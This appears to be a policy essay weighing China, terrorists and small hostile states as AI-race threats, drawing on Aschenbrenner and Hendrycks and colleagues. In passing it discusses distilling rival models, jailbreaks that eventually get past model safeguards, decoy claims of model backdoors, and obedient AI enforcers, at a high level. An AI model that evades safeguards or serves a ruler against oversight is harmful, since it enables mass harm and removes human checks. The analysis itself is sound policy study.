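DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. It plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and together they would add capacity equivalent to only about one more Horinger.

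It is less clear whether Chinese chips are good enough to train a leading model. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) examines that claim. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are good enough, and the remaining problem is how few there are.

The rules on selling American chips to China have loosened since Aschenbrenner wrote, though he expected them to tighten. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* recounts that the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, a system of limits on chip exports, in May 2025. That December the administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China if the government got a 25 percent cut. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected, arguing in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million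 H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. But Beijing has discouraged Chinese companies from importing H200s, apparently to protect Huawei's market.

Renting computing power was even easier, because as of May 2026 no rule capped how much a Chinese customer could rent from a foreign cloud company, even on chips more advanced than the H200. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) adds that the cloud companies don't publish how much they rent out.

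Huawei's 4 percent therefore understates the computing power that Chinese labs have had to work with, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Months behind

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had seen. On DeepSeek's own choice of tests, the model was about as good as American ones released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) found it about eight months behind. Some of its results, as percentages of tasks solved, help explain the difference:

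| Test | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench, unpublished (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek nearly keeps up on the first two tests, which are public, so developers can prepare for them. It falls well behind on the last two, which are harder to prepare for. CAISI also combines all its tests into one scale, on which GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek, giving it roughly fourteen times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI belongs to one of the governments in the race, but it chose its tests before it saw the results. DeepSeek's own technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026),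 also puts the model three to six months behind.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent. Percentages can mislead when scores are near the maximum. A model that gets 94 percent of questions right is only three points behind one that gets 97 percent, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

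The Chinese company Moonshot reopened the argument in July by releasing Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot had published, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. CAISI and its British counterpart then tested how well Kimi K3 could exploit flaws in software. It was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* (2026).

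The best American models that the public can use are probably four to eight months ahead of China's. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected China to catch up during 2025, which was too early. The lead in unreleased models could be longer, since American labs have more computing power. CFR suggests that the gap may be widening as American companies use AI to speed up their research.

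China is only months behind despite having much less computing power, because training one excellent model takes only part of a country's computing power and a follower can skip experiments that the leader has shown to be dead ends. RAND argues that comparing the best models therefore misses the main American advantage, the total number of chips. Chips determine how many copies of a model a country can run. If AI systems took over AI research, the country with more copies would have more researchers, and the shortage of chips would hurt China much more than it does now.

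### Theft and distillation

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. *Lock Down the Labs*, his chapter on security, describes two things a spy might want: a model's weights, which would let China run the model without training it, and the methods used to build it, which someone could explain in an hour-long phone call. He thought the methods could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or 100 times larger.

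The clearest public case is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Aschenbrenner thinks Ding was caught only because he did other foolish things, such as promptly starting companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. But Ding took secrets about Google's AI chips, not model weights.

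No comparable case has come to light in which the Chinese state stole a leading model's weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because skilled spies can go undetected for a long time. Aschenbrenner notes that governments find dozens of unknown software flaws a year, which take seven years on average to detect. He also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all American AI research every night. If so, it's a little surprising that Chinese models do so much worse on unpublished tests, though a lab with too few chips might be unable to use everything it stole.

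The best check on the forecast is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* credits Aschenbrenner with predicting them. OpenAI released its first, o1, later in 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, so a major breakthrough did reach China well before his deadline. But R1 can be explained without espionage. DeepSeek published its method, and researchers can learn a good deal from papers and from studying a rival's product. Aschenbrenner was right about how fast ideas would spread, but the evidence doesn't show that China stole them.

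Chinese labs also have a cheaper method, called distillation. A lab sends a stronger model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The lab needs accounts with the stronger model's owner, but it doesn't need to break into the owner's systems. OpenAI has accused Chinese labs of doing this, and Anthropic has said that Chinese labs collected millions of exchanges with its model Claude. Both companies have an interest in making their rivals look like copycats, and DeepSeek has made technical advances of its own.

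Distillation would fit the pattern of the test results. A student model learns from the teacher model's answers, so it should do well on common kinds of question and worse on unusual ones. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American companies try to stop their models from helping with attacks, which would leave a distiller with few examples to copy. If this explanation is right, distillation helps China follow American labs closely but does little to help it overtake them. An American lab that kept its best model to itself would also prevent others from distilling it.

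### Models that nobody has to steal

Aschenbrenner expected secrecy to work if labs took it seriously. The leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, so he predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead of open models. That was probably his clearest mistake, since the best open-weight models, which now come from China, have stayed close behind, as Epoch AI's four-month figure indicates. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. Kimi K3 then overtook it.

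Because anyone can download a published model, a thief gains only the lead that the best secret model has over the best published one, which in 2026 is a matter of months. Perfect security at every American lab would therefore protect only that lead. How much it matters depends on whether a few months can be decisive.

American companies can download Kimi K3's weights as easily as Chinese companies can, so Chinese labs are giving away the advantage that Aschenbrenner feared they would keep to themselves. They might stop releasing weights if they ever got ahead. The weights also don't include the training data or methods needed to reproduce the model.

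### How secure a lab has to be

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to be able to keep out the Chinese state, but in 2024 they were far from it. Google DeepMind put itself at 0 on its own scale of security levels, which ran from 0 to 4. A level of about 1.5 would stop terrorist groups and cybercriminals, 3 would stop North Korea, and 4 would give a lab a chance against the most capable governments.

Aschenbrenner proposed data centers with no outside connections and with guards like those at the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for handling secret intelligence, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made doing so its top priority, and that only something like a government project could get the odds below 10 percent. *Safety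 Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report for a similar conclusion, that stopping determined states may be impossible without government help. Aschenbrenner accepted that these measures would slow research, but he thought a country was better off working at 90 percent speed and keeping its secrets than working at full speed and letting others get them.

Hendrycks and colleagues call security against a superpower implausible. Closing every route for spies could take years of extreme effort, and the labs would lose many of their best people. Hendrycks and colleagues write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many other employees might also fail the vetting for secret work. Forcing these people out would send their talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated. They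 would settle for security that can stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release the model weights on principle. They also suggest modest measures, such as closing the blinds during presentations. Aschenbrenner complained that anyone could learn secrets by looking through office windows.

Aschenbrenner's own reasoning supports them on personnel. If someone can pass on the recipe for AGI in an hour, then dismissing hundreds of researchers who know it, and who may well go home to China, would probably leak it. He had heard that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, emailed job offers to nearly everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper. He would answer that perhaps only dozens of people need to know the details of each breakthrough, and that a lab can vet and watch that many without dismissing anyone.

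Hendrycks and colleagues are less persuasive about model weights. A lab can keep weights on isolated machines and limit who has access to them, whatever its researchers' nationalities. Even security well short of a missile base's could mean that China needs a major operation to steal them, when it might otherwise only have to bribe a cleaner. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* agrees that AI companies are a long way from keeping out a determined state and that doing so would slow research a lot, but it maintains that lesser security is still worth having.

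The disagreement also offers some evidence of how each side ranks its enemies. Aschenbrenner would put the labs under something close to government control to keep Beijing from stealing their model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues would accept some Chinese theft of weights. They think the public release of a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat, because terrorists could use it and nobody could take it back.

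### Capability alone

China is the only foreign country close to the leading American labs. Its models are months behind and its chips years behind, and without imported or rented hardware it almost certainly can't outbuild the United States this decade. China could close the gap in models overnight by stealing the weights of a leading American model, but it would still have far fewer chips to run them on.

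That makes China a more capable rival than most Americans expected in 2024, though a weaker one than Aschenbrenner feared. But if capability decided the ranking, the American labs would come first, because they have the best models and the most chips, and they already have the weights that a rival would have to steal. An author who ranks China above them has to believe that China's intentions are much worse.

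## China's regime and intentions as the reason for putting it first

Many American writers treat the danger of a Chinese lead as too obvious to need an argument. Sexton (2025), in *What is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, warns that building superintelligence is risky but that letting China build it first is even riskier. He argues that if American companies stopped, companies in China and elsewhere would gladly take their place, and authoritarians might control the future of AI.

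Worries about authoritarian control may concern what the Chinese Communist Party has already done, what any dictator could do with obedient machines, or what everyone would lose if one set of values became permanent. Aschenbrenner raises all three in about a page without distinguishing them. The distinction matters because they support different conclusions, and only the first is specifically about China.

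### The Party's record

Aschenbrenner admits he does "not know the intentions of the CCP", so he points to its record. The Party still honors Mao Zedong, whose rule killed 40 to 80 million people by the estimates he quotes. It put a million Uyghurs in camps and crushed a free Hong Kong. It tracks people through their phones, DNA databases and facial recognition, censors text messages, and recruits citizens to report on their neighbors. When students abroad go to a protest, police may call in their family in China. The Party has made Xi Jinping ruler for life, threatens to take Taiwan by force and "reeducate" its people, and wants a world order centered on China.

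The list shows that the Party is ruthless, but it is much weaker evidence that the Party wants to rule the world. Most of its items concern people the Party already rules. Only Taiwan and the China-centered order are about foreign policy, and Beijing regards Taiwan as Chinese territory. An invasion of Taiwan would still be a war against a free society, but it would be little evidence of what China plans for Brazil or France.

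Aschenbrenner can reply that he doesn't need to prove the Party would abuse superintelligence. He allows that it might behave responsibly and leave other countries alone, but he thinks losing the race would "risk it all". If a Chinese monopoly had even a one-in-twenty chance of ending in permanent global tyranny, most people would go to great lengths to avoid it. This is sensible reasoning, like the case for buying insurance, but it holds only if such a monopoly is possible. It also applies equally to any other actor who might gain a monopoly and has a one-in-twenty chance of abusing it.

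### How a dictatorship could become permanent

A dictator needs police, soldiers and informers to enforce his rule, and any of them may refuse. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it. Other commanders obeyed, so the crackdown went ahead. In Romania that December, the army changed sides, and the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu was executed three days later.

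Aschenbrenner describes how superintelligence could remove this weakness. AI systems loyal to the ruler would individually assess every citizen for dissent, using nearly perfect lie detectors. Millions of robots would do the policing, leaving the ruler little reason to fear a revolt. If he also controlled a robot army programmed to obey him perfectly, he would have little reason to fear a coup either.

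Within a month of Mao's death in September 1976, the head of the leadership's bodyguards helped arrest Mao's widow and her closest allies. Two years later, the Party began the reforms that undid much of what Mao had built. AI bodyguards programmed to protect Mao's policies might have arrested the reformers.

Hendrycks and colleagues share this fear. They write that AI surveillance might enable "an unshakable totalitarian regime", but they don't link the warning to any particular country.

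"Permanent" may still overstate how long such a regime would last. Dictatorships also end because the ruler dies and his heirs quarrel, or because they lose a war or run out of money. A ruler who relied on machines would have to trust the engineers who trained them, and those engineers could train them to obey someone else. He would also have to keep the machines under control, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee for superintelligence. But the regime would be a disaster even if it lasted only two centuries.

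This is probably Aschenbrenner's most important argument, but it supports an American race for superintelligence less than he suggests. China could build such a police state even if it came second, and perhaps with AI well short of superintelligence. An American lead would help the Chinese people only if Washington used it to interfere in China, and Aschenbrenner proposes promising not to. Once the United States is clearly winning, he would offer Beijing a deal in which America stays out of China's affairs and shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, while China accepts rules on safety and the spread of weapons. The Party could then make its rule over 1.4 billion people permanent with American consent.

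An American victory is therefore supposed to prevent the Party from ruling everyone else, a danger that depends on its intentions abroad. Anyone else who commanded the machines could use the same mechanism, although a would-be dictator in a democracy would first have to get past courts and elections.

### Not knowing which values are right

Aschenbrenner says he supports freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. His fear of dictators therefore rests on more than the view that "our values are better". People have been certain of many things that later generations found absurd or cruel, so he puts his faith in competition, experiment and the correction of errors. A world government run by the Party could enforce its idea of truth completely, and nobody would be able to discover that it was mistaken.

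This argument has an advantage over a simple preference for American values. Someone who thought the Party was right about most things could still accept it, because even a good doctrine probably contains mistakes. Slavery had respectable defenders for centuries, and a superintelligent state that had locked in the best opinions of 1750 would have kept slavery.

The argument justifies ranking China first only if the United States would leave room for correction after it won. Aschenbrenner hopes it would, but he also writes that superintelligence would let those who wield it crush dissent and impose their "grand plan for humanity", and that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist. He wants to rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the US Constitution, who divided power because they expected officeholders to be tempted. The argument therefore supports an American lead only to the extent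 that this division of power survives the race.

### A strategy that begins with fear

In the chapter on rivalry between states in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues begin with a world that has no central authority, and they include no list of crimes. States can't count on anyone's help, so they build up their own strength. The competition comes "not from a desire for dominance" but from the need to protect themselves. A state that grows quickly alarms its rivals even if it means no harm.

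An American bid for monopoly is therefore a threat too. Hendrycks and colleagues map out what might happen if Washington started a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and the possible outcomes include the United States crushing China and the reverse. They expect the typical result to be extreme escalation and the worst to be the death of everyone. They don't suggest that Beijing would be wrong to feel threatened by a project whose stated goal was to dominate it. They also count China among the "more responsible states" that they want to keep in control of advanced chips, so that terrorists and rogue regimes don't get them.

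Hendrycks and colleagues aren't neutral, though. They say early on that they want the Western world to stay at the forefront, and their bias is clearest when they discuss Taiwan, which makes nearly all high-end AI chips. They report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within ten years in double digits. An invasion would cut off the West's supply of new chips but do much less damage to China, which has been spending heavily on its own chip factories. China might then gain a decisive lead in AI and become the only superpower. They propose that Western governments subsidize chip factories at home.

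Their discussion of smuggling has a similar bias. It is in a chapter on keeping AI from rogue actors, but the example is a company in Singapore that illegally sends its chips to China.

This is consistent with their starting point. If every state looks after its own interests, Western advisers will look after the West's, and they can want chip factories in Arizona without thinking China is wicked. A strategist in Beijing could accept the whole analysis and conclude that China should end its dependence on American chips. That strategist couldn't use Aschenbrenner's argument in the same way, because it depends on the difference between the two regimes.

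### Whether a state's regime predicts its conduct

Political scientists have long argued about this difference. Realists think a state's position among other states explains most of what it does. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that because no one stands above states to protect them, "security is the highest end", and states that neglect it suffer. On this view, that pressure makes very different governments act alike.

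John Mearsheimer went further in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), arguing that states can never be sure of one another's intentions, so the safest course is to become as powerful as possible. In his theory, how much power Germany had in 1905 is what counts, regardless of whether it was democratic or autocratic, or led by Bismarck or Hitler. Mearsheimer thought no state could dominate the whole world, with the unlikely exception of one that gained clear nuclear superiority. A strategic monopoly through superintelligence would be that exception, and his theory implies that any great power would take it if it could.

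The opposing tradition goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant argued that citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to vote for one, while a monarch can start one for trivial reasons without giving up his banquets or hunting parties. Michael Doyle revived the idea in 1983 with *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs*, which found that established liberal states had not gone to war with one another. Scholars still disagree about why, but the pattern is one of the strongest in the study of war.

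On this view, a democratic China would frighten Americans much less. But Doyle's finding is about pairs of democracies. He also found that liberal states fight many wars against illiberal states, and sometimes start them. The theory therefore implies that the United States and China are a dangerous pair, but not which of them would attack.

Robot armies would weaken the restraint Kant described, since a democracy that used them could start a war about as painlessly as his monarch.

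Aschenbrenner sounds like a realist when he says that peace depends on American military superiority, and like Kant when he explains why the superiority should be American. Someone can hold both views. But if Mearsheimer is right that nobody can safely trust a state with a monopoly, then China is right to fear an American one, whatever assurances the United States gives.

### Whether Beijing is racing

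In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected China to start racing toward superintelligence only once the Party "wakes up to AGI", and he wanted Americans to plan for that. The prediction has become part of a common argument against caution, which the journalist Thompson (2026) describes in *How China Thinks About AI*. According to this argument, America should slow down before it builds something it can't control, but it can't unless China does too, and China won't. Thompson has often heard this from people in the AI industry who began by saying they weren't China experts.

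AI is central to China's official plans, but AGI barely appears in them. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the five-year plan to 2030, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The writer Johanna Costigan finds just one passage that comes close to AGI, a line encouraging the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The Chinese term stresses a system's range of uses, while American definitions of AGI usually stress humanlike intelligence. The government's 2026 work report doesn't mention AGI. Most of the effort goes into AI+, a program to put AI into industry, science and public services.

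The plan is still competitive. Chorzempa notes its references to storming "heavily fortified positions" and to "fierce international competition". He also finds it strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan, whose goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Someone who read only the two plans could easily conclude that America was the country to worry about.

In July 2026 Xi Jinping opened China's main AI conference, in Shanghai. According to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he called for open-source development and said AI must always stay under human control. He also urged countries not to stretch national security too far or put one country's security above another's. People's Daily's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports that he also asked how humans can get along with thinking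 machines. Kristy Loke, one of several specialists who give their impressions of the conference in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), thinks that by emphasizing openness Xi implicitly rejects the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive.

However, speeches commit a government to little, and a country that is behind has obvious reasons to recommend sharing. Graylin notes July press reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models. If Beijing imposed them, Loke's reading would be much harder to defend.

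Spending is better evidence of China's intentions, because it commits resources. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that China puts roughly $50 billion into its chip industry every year, as much as the whole US CHIPS Act. The two figures cover different things, but a state would hardly spend so little if it thought its survival depended on reaching superintelligence first.

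Beijing's reluctance to import Nvidia's H200 chips is even more revealing, because it suggests a government preparing for decades of rivalry in which its worst weakness is dependence on American suppliers. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and thought it would be decisive, would have bought all the chips it could get.

Some of China's companies are more ambitious than its government. Thompson reports that in a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was devoted to building AGI. According to Graylin and colleagues, the state now owns part of DeepSeek. *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (Chow 2026) describes a race to build AI that improves itself, in which Chinese developers are trying to catch up with the US. The blogger jacquesthibs reports in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) that Zhipu, another leading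 lab, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

These companies may define AGI differently from Americans. Graylin found that Chinese labs tend to define it as AI smart enough to do human work, and to treat it as one long-term goal among several. Thompson quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who says Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to arrive gradually because it will need experience of the physical world, for instance through robots. The blogger's own impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. A firm with those beliefs could want AI that does office work without imagining that its government might use it to disarm the United States.

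Specialists have become less sure whether China is racing to build AGI. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* called the race a powerful but misleading story. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer and a Skeptic. A year later, Thompson found that the skeptics were becoming less confident. Chorzempa told him that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe, though he called himself an outlier. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment replied, in effect, that Americans fit every new result into a story about AGI, while China's leaders see AI as something that improves a huge number of industries. There is less dispute about China's actual progress. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* judges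 that China is not close to automating AI research.

Beijing's safety policy is just as hard to interpret. After talking to people close to the regulators, Graylin concluded that "safety" still mainly means control of information, and that labs give little thought to losing control of AI. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking. He described a growing network of institutes that test advanced models, but saw little public evidence that the strongest of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could legally demand to see a company's model before release.

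Triolo's view gained support in November. jacquesthibs reports that *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published a warning that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop its own goals and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject from such an authoritative outlet, though the article didn't propose slowing down. A few days later, President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails". China's account of the meeting was short and added little.

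Overall, the evidence is against a state-led Chinese sprint to superintelligence, at least through November 2026. Chinese companies are trying to keep up with America's, and the government wants AI used throughout the economy on terms it can control. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as intent on domestic use that they can monitor and steer at every level. That should reassure Americans more than Chinese citizens, whose use of AI would be monitored. The Party could also change its mind quickly if it came to share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence, and a visible American project to win the race would be one way to persuade it.

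### From repression to conquest

Beijing could avoid a race and still be dangerous once it had superintelligence. The repression in China that Aschenbrenner cites matters most if it predicts how Beijing would act abroad, but he supports that prediction only with general history. He writes that tyranny twice threatened the globe in the twentieth century and that the record of dictators like China's "is not pretty".

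History gives mixed evidence that governments treat other countries the way they treat their own citizens. Nazi Germany murdered its own citizens and then invaded most of Europe, but Franco's Spain killed and jailed its opponents without trying to conquer its neighbors. Britain in the 1920s had a free press and let most adults vote, yet its empire ruled about a quarter of the world's people, few of whom had any say in the matter.

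China has also been in a situation something like the one Aschenbrenner fears, when it acquired nuclear weapons under Mao. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. Mao had just presided over a famine that killed tens of millions, and his record made the prospect of him having a bomb look intolerable. China tested one in 1964, promised never to use nuclear weapons first and kept its arsenal small for decades. It fought border wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979, withdrew most of its troops soon after each, and has not fought a full-scale war since.

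That is some evidence that a murderous government can be cautious abroad. But Mao faced two superpowers that could have destroyed him, so his caution doesn't show how China would behave if it had a strategic monopoly and faced no such threat. The same doubt applies to every state, though the United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer anyone.

Research on dictatorships suggests that who can punish the leader is a better guide to the risk than the total number of a regime's victims. Jessica Weeks found in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014) that civilian dictatorships in which senior officials could remove the ruler started conflicts about as rarely as democracies did. Regimes in which one man had escaped such control were more aggressive. China after Mao looked like the cautious kind. Xi has since abolished the presidential term limit and surrounded himself with loyalists,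 so a ruler for life may be the most relevant item on Aschenbrenner's list. Obedient AI soldiers would increase the risk by freeing the ruler from the officials who might restrain him.

Chinese police have visited the families of students abroad because the Party treats criticism in London or Toronto as a threat to its rule in Beijing. That gives it a reason to want power over people it doesn't govern. It could make foreign governments silence its critics without annexing anyone, and with a large lead in AI it could put much more pressure on those governments.

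Doyle wrote in 1986 that liberal states approach illiberal regimes with a "presumption of enmity", because they suspect that a government that is aggressive toward its own people will treat foreigners the same way. The Chinese Communist Party has given Taiwan, and Chinese dissidents wherever they live, plenty of grounds for that presumption. Its hostility toward the rest of the world is still mostly presumed, and much of the case for ranking China first depends on that presumption.

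## Terrorists and small hostile states

Hendrycks and colleagues use Aum Shinrikyo as their example of a rogue actor. The Japanese cult proved its hostility in 1995, when it released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They worry that a similar group guided by AI could do far worse. A disease spreads by itself, so one small release could become a worldwide calamity. They recall that the Black Death, which nobody designed, killed about half of Europe's population.

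The description of Aum Shinrikyo as a cult with limited expertise understates its efforts. Aum had trained scientists and plenty of money, and it tried and failed to make biological weapons before it used sarin in Tokyo. How much AI adds to the threat depends on whether good advice would have been enough for those attempts to succeed.

### Deterrence for some, denial for others

Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring great powers but keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors, whom they consider too unpredictable to deter. They model this nonproliferation policy on efforts to keep fissile material from terrorists.

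This rule sorts enemies by which response works against them, not by how dangerous they are.

The harms also differ in kind. A state with a strategic monopoly might rule everyone while killing few people, whereas a cult with an engineered virus might kill hundreds of millions. To rank the two, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to decide how many deaths are as bad as permanent subjection and estimate how likely each outcome is, but they do neither.

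The weakest part of the rule is that it groups small hostile states with terrorists. North Korea has a capital and a ruling family that wants to survive. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006 but has never used one in war, so threats seem to deter it from at least that. A better reason for denying it AI is that denial might succeed, since North Korea, unlike China, can't make advanced chips.

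### Chips, weights and public models

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chip sellers apply for a license identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centers to count the chips, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor them between visits. Officials would also check the disposal of worn-out chips so that nobody could quietly resell them.

Software on the chips could do some of this work. A chip can estimate its position by timing signals from several known landmarks. The estimate may be off by hundreds of kilometers but is usually good enough to identify the country. The software could also require periodic reauthorization and shut the chip down without it, much as a stolen iPhone can be locked. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that smugglers would still get some working chips through.

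Tracking chips should work much better against a state than against a cult, because a government that wants to run thousands of AI scientists needs thousands of chips. A cult needs only one copy of a model that will answer its questions. A published model as large as Kimi K3 would, when compressed, fit on a single server with eight Nvidia B300 chips, and many companies rent out such servers.

Hendrycks and colleagues want security for model weights that stops idealistic insiders as well as terrorists. Such insiders may believe that information should be free, or that AI systems should be free. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Sutton, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, as saying that "we should not resist succession" by AI. An employee who published a model's weights for such reasons would also make them available to terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues would let companies vet job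 applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows. They also suggest that a company announce it has hidden backdoors in its models, whether or not it has, so that thieves could not fully trust a stolen model.

When anyone can use a model through a company's website, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that check both questions and answers. Developers can also check who their customers are and give a virologist with a verified job more help than an anonymous new user. The paper proposes adding government tests of these safeguards and a legal presumption that a developer is partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause great harm.

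The safeguards have improved, but people still get around them. Hendrycks and colleagues point to systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had tested more than 30 leading models by December 2025 and found all of them still vulnerable, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). Needing tens of thousands of attempts will stop most people working alone, but once someone finds a method that works, it can spread online in an afternoon.

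### When a technology should spread

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a test for whether everyone should have a technology that can be used for good or ill. They first ask whether it helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, as encryption arguably does, it should spread widely. If it helps attackers more, they then ask whether the harm can scale. Lock picks help burglars, but a burglar can rob only one house at a time, so their sale is open to debate. If a technology favors attackers and the harm could grow into a catastrophe, governments should limit access to it.

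Engineered diseases are hard to defend against because a new virus can multiply faster than anyone can develop a treatment, and many existing viruses still have no cure.

AI's effect on hacking is more mixed, because its skill at finding software flaws could make browsers safer but water systems more vulnerable. Google updates Chrome so often that a newly found flaw may not stay useful to attackers for long. Power grids and water systems can run outdated software for years, sometimes because they can't stop for repairs or because the company that wrote the software has gone out of business.

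The test suits a technology with one main use, but an AI model that can design a virus may also be able to help design a vaccine and do someone's taxes. A developer who publishes the model's weights releases all of those abilities together. Hendrycks and colleagues judge the model by its most dangerous ability. That is reasonable when the worst case is a pandemic, but it can mean withholding much useful technology, so they want exceptions for verified researchers.

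### Published weights and stolen weights

The test helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing a model that can help build weapons of mass destruction "may pose a far greater threat" than a rival superpower stealing it. Publication would give the model to terrorists, who are much more likely than a superpower to make a biological weapon.

A superpower also gains less from such a model, because it already has nuclear weapons and thousands of biologists. On this view, an American company that published the model in good faith could do more damage than a Chinese spy who stole it.

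The claim compares two ways a model could get out, and it applies only to models that help with weapons of mass destruction. A superpower that stole a system capable of fully autonomous AI research might use it to seek a monopoly, and the paper treats that as an emergency. Still, most American debate about security at AI labs starts from Chinese espionage, and Hendrycks and colleagues would start elsewhere.

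Aschenbrenner worries about theft by small states as well as by China, and thinks North Korea or Iran could steal the weights of a superintelligence if labs stay as insecure as they were in 2024. According to the US government assessments he quotes, North Korea has a national program to develop biological weapons but only "limited ability" to genetically engineer organisms. He suspects that the program is limited mainly by the talent of a small circle of scientists, and asks what would happen if they had the help of millions of superintelligent systems. He also expects weapons to keep getting cheaper, until even terrorist groups could afford new diseases.

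He calls new means of mass death the greatest existential risk from AGI, on the historical view, but terrorists and small states do not come first in his strategy. His remedies are secure labs and an American lead, which he also wants because of China. The lead would let the United States enforce rules on weapons afterward, as it did with nuclear technology. The threat from rogue actors strengthens his case for winning the race without changing what he would do.

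North Korea would also need a large data center to run those millions of systems. Running stolen weights on a few smuggled servers might give its scientists some brilliant AI assistants, but not millions of them. Chip tracking therefore provides some protection even after a theft, a point Aschenbrenner omits from his account of the danger.

### How much AI helps beginners with biology

AISI's December 2025 review, as MLex summarizes it, found that AI models far surpassed experts with PhDs in some aspects of biology and chemistry. But a model's exam results don't show what a beginner can do with its help. Mitre described this gap between knowing and building to senators.

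In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had teams play attackers and plan biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no significant difference between the two groups in how workable they were. Those chatbots dated from 2023, and later ones give much better answers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang and colleagues report that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate on biology problems as beginners with only the internet.

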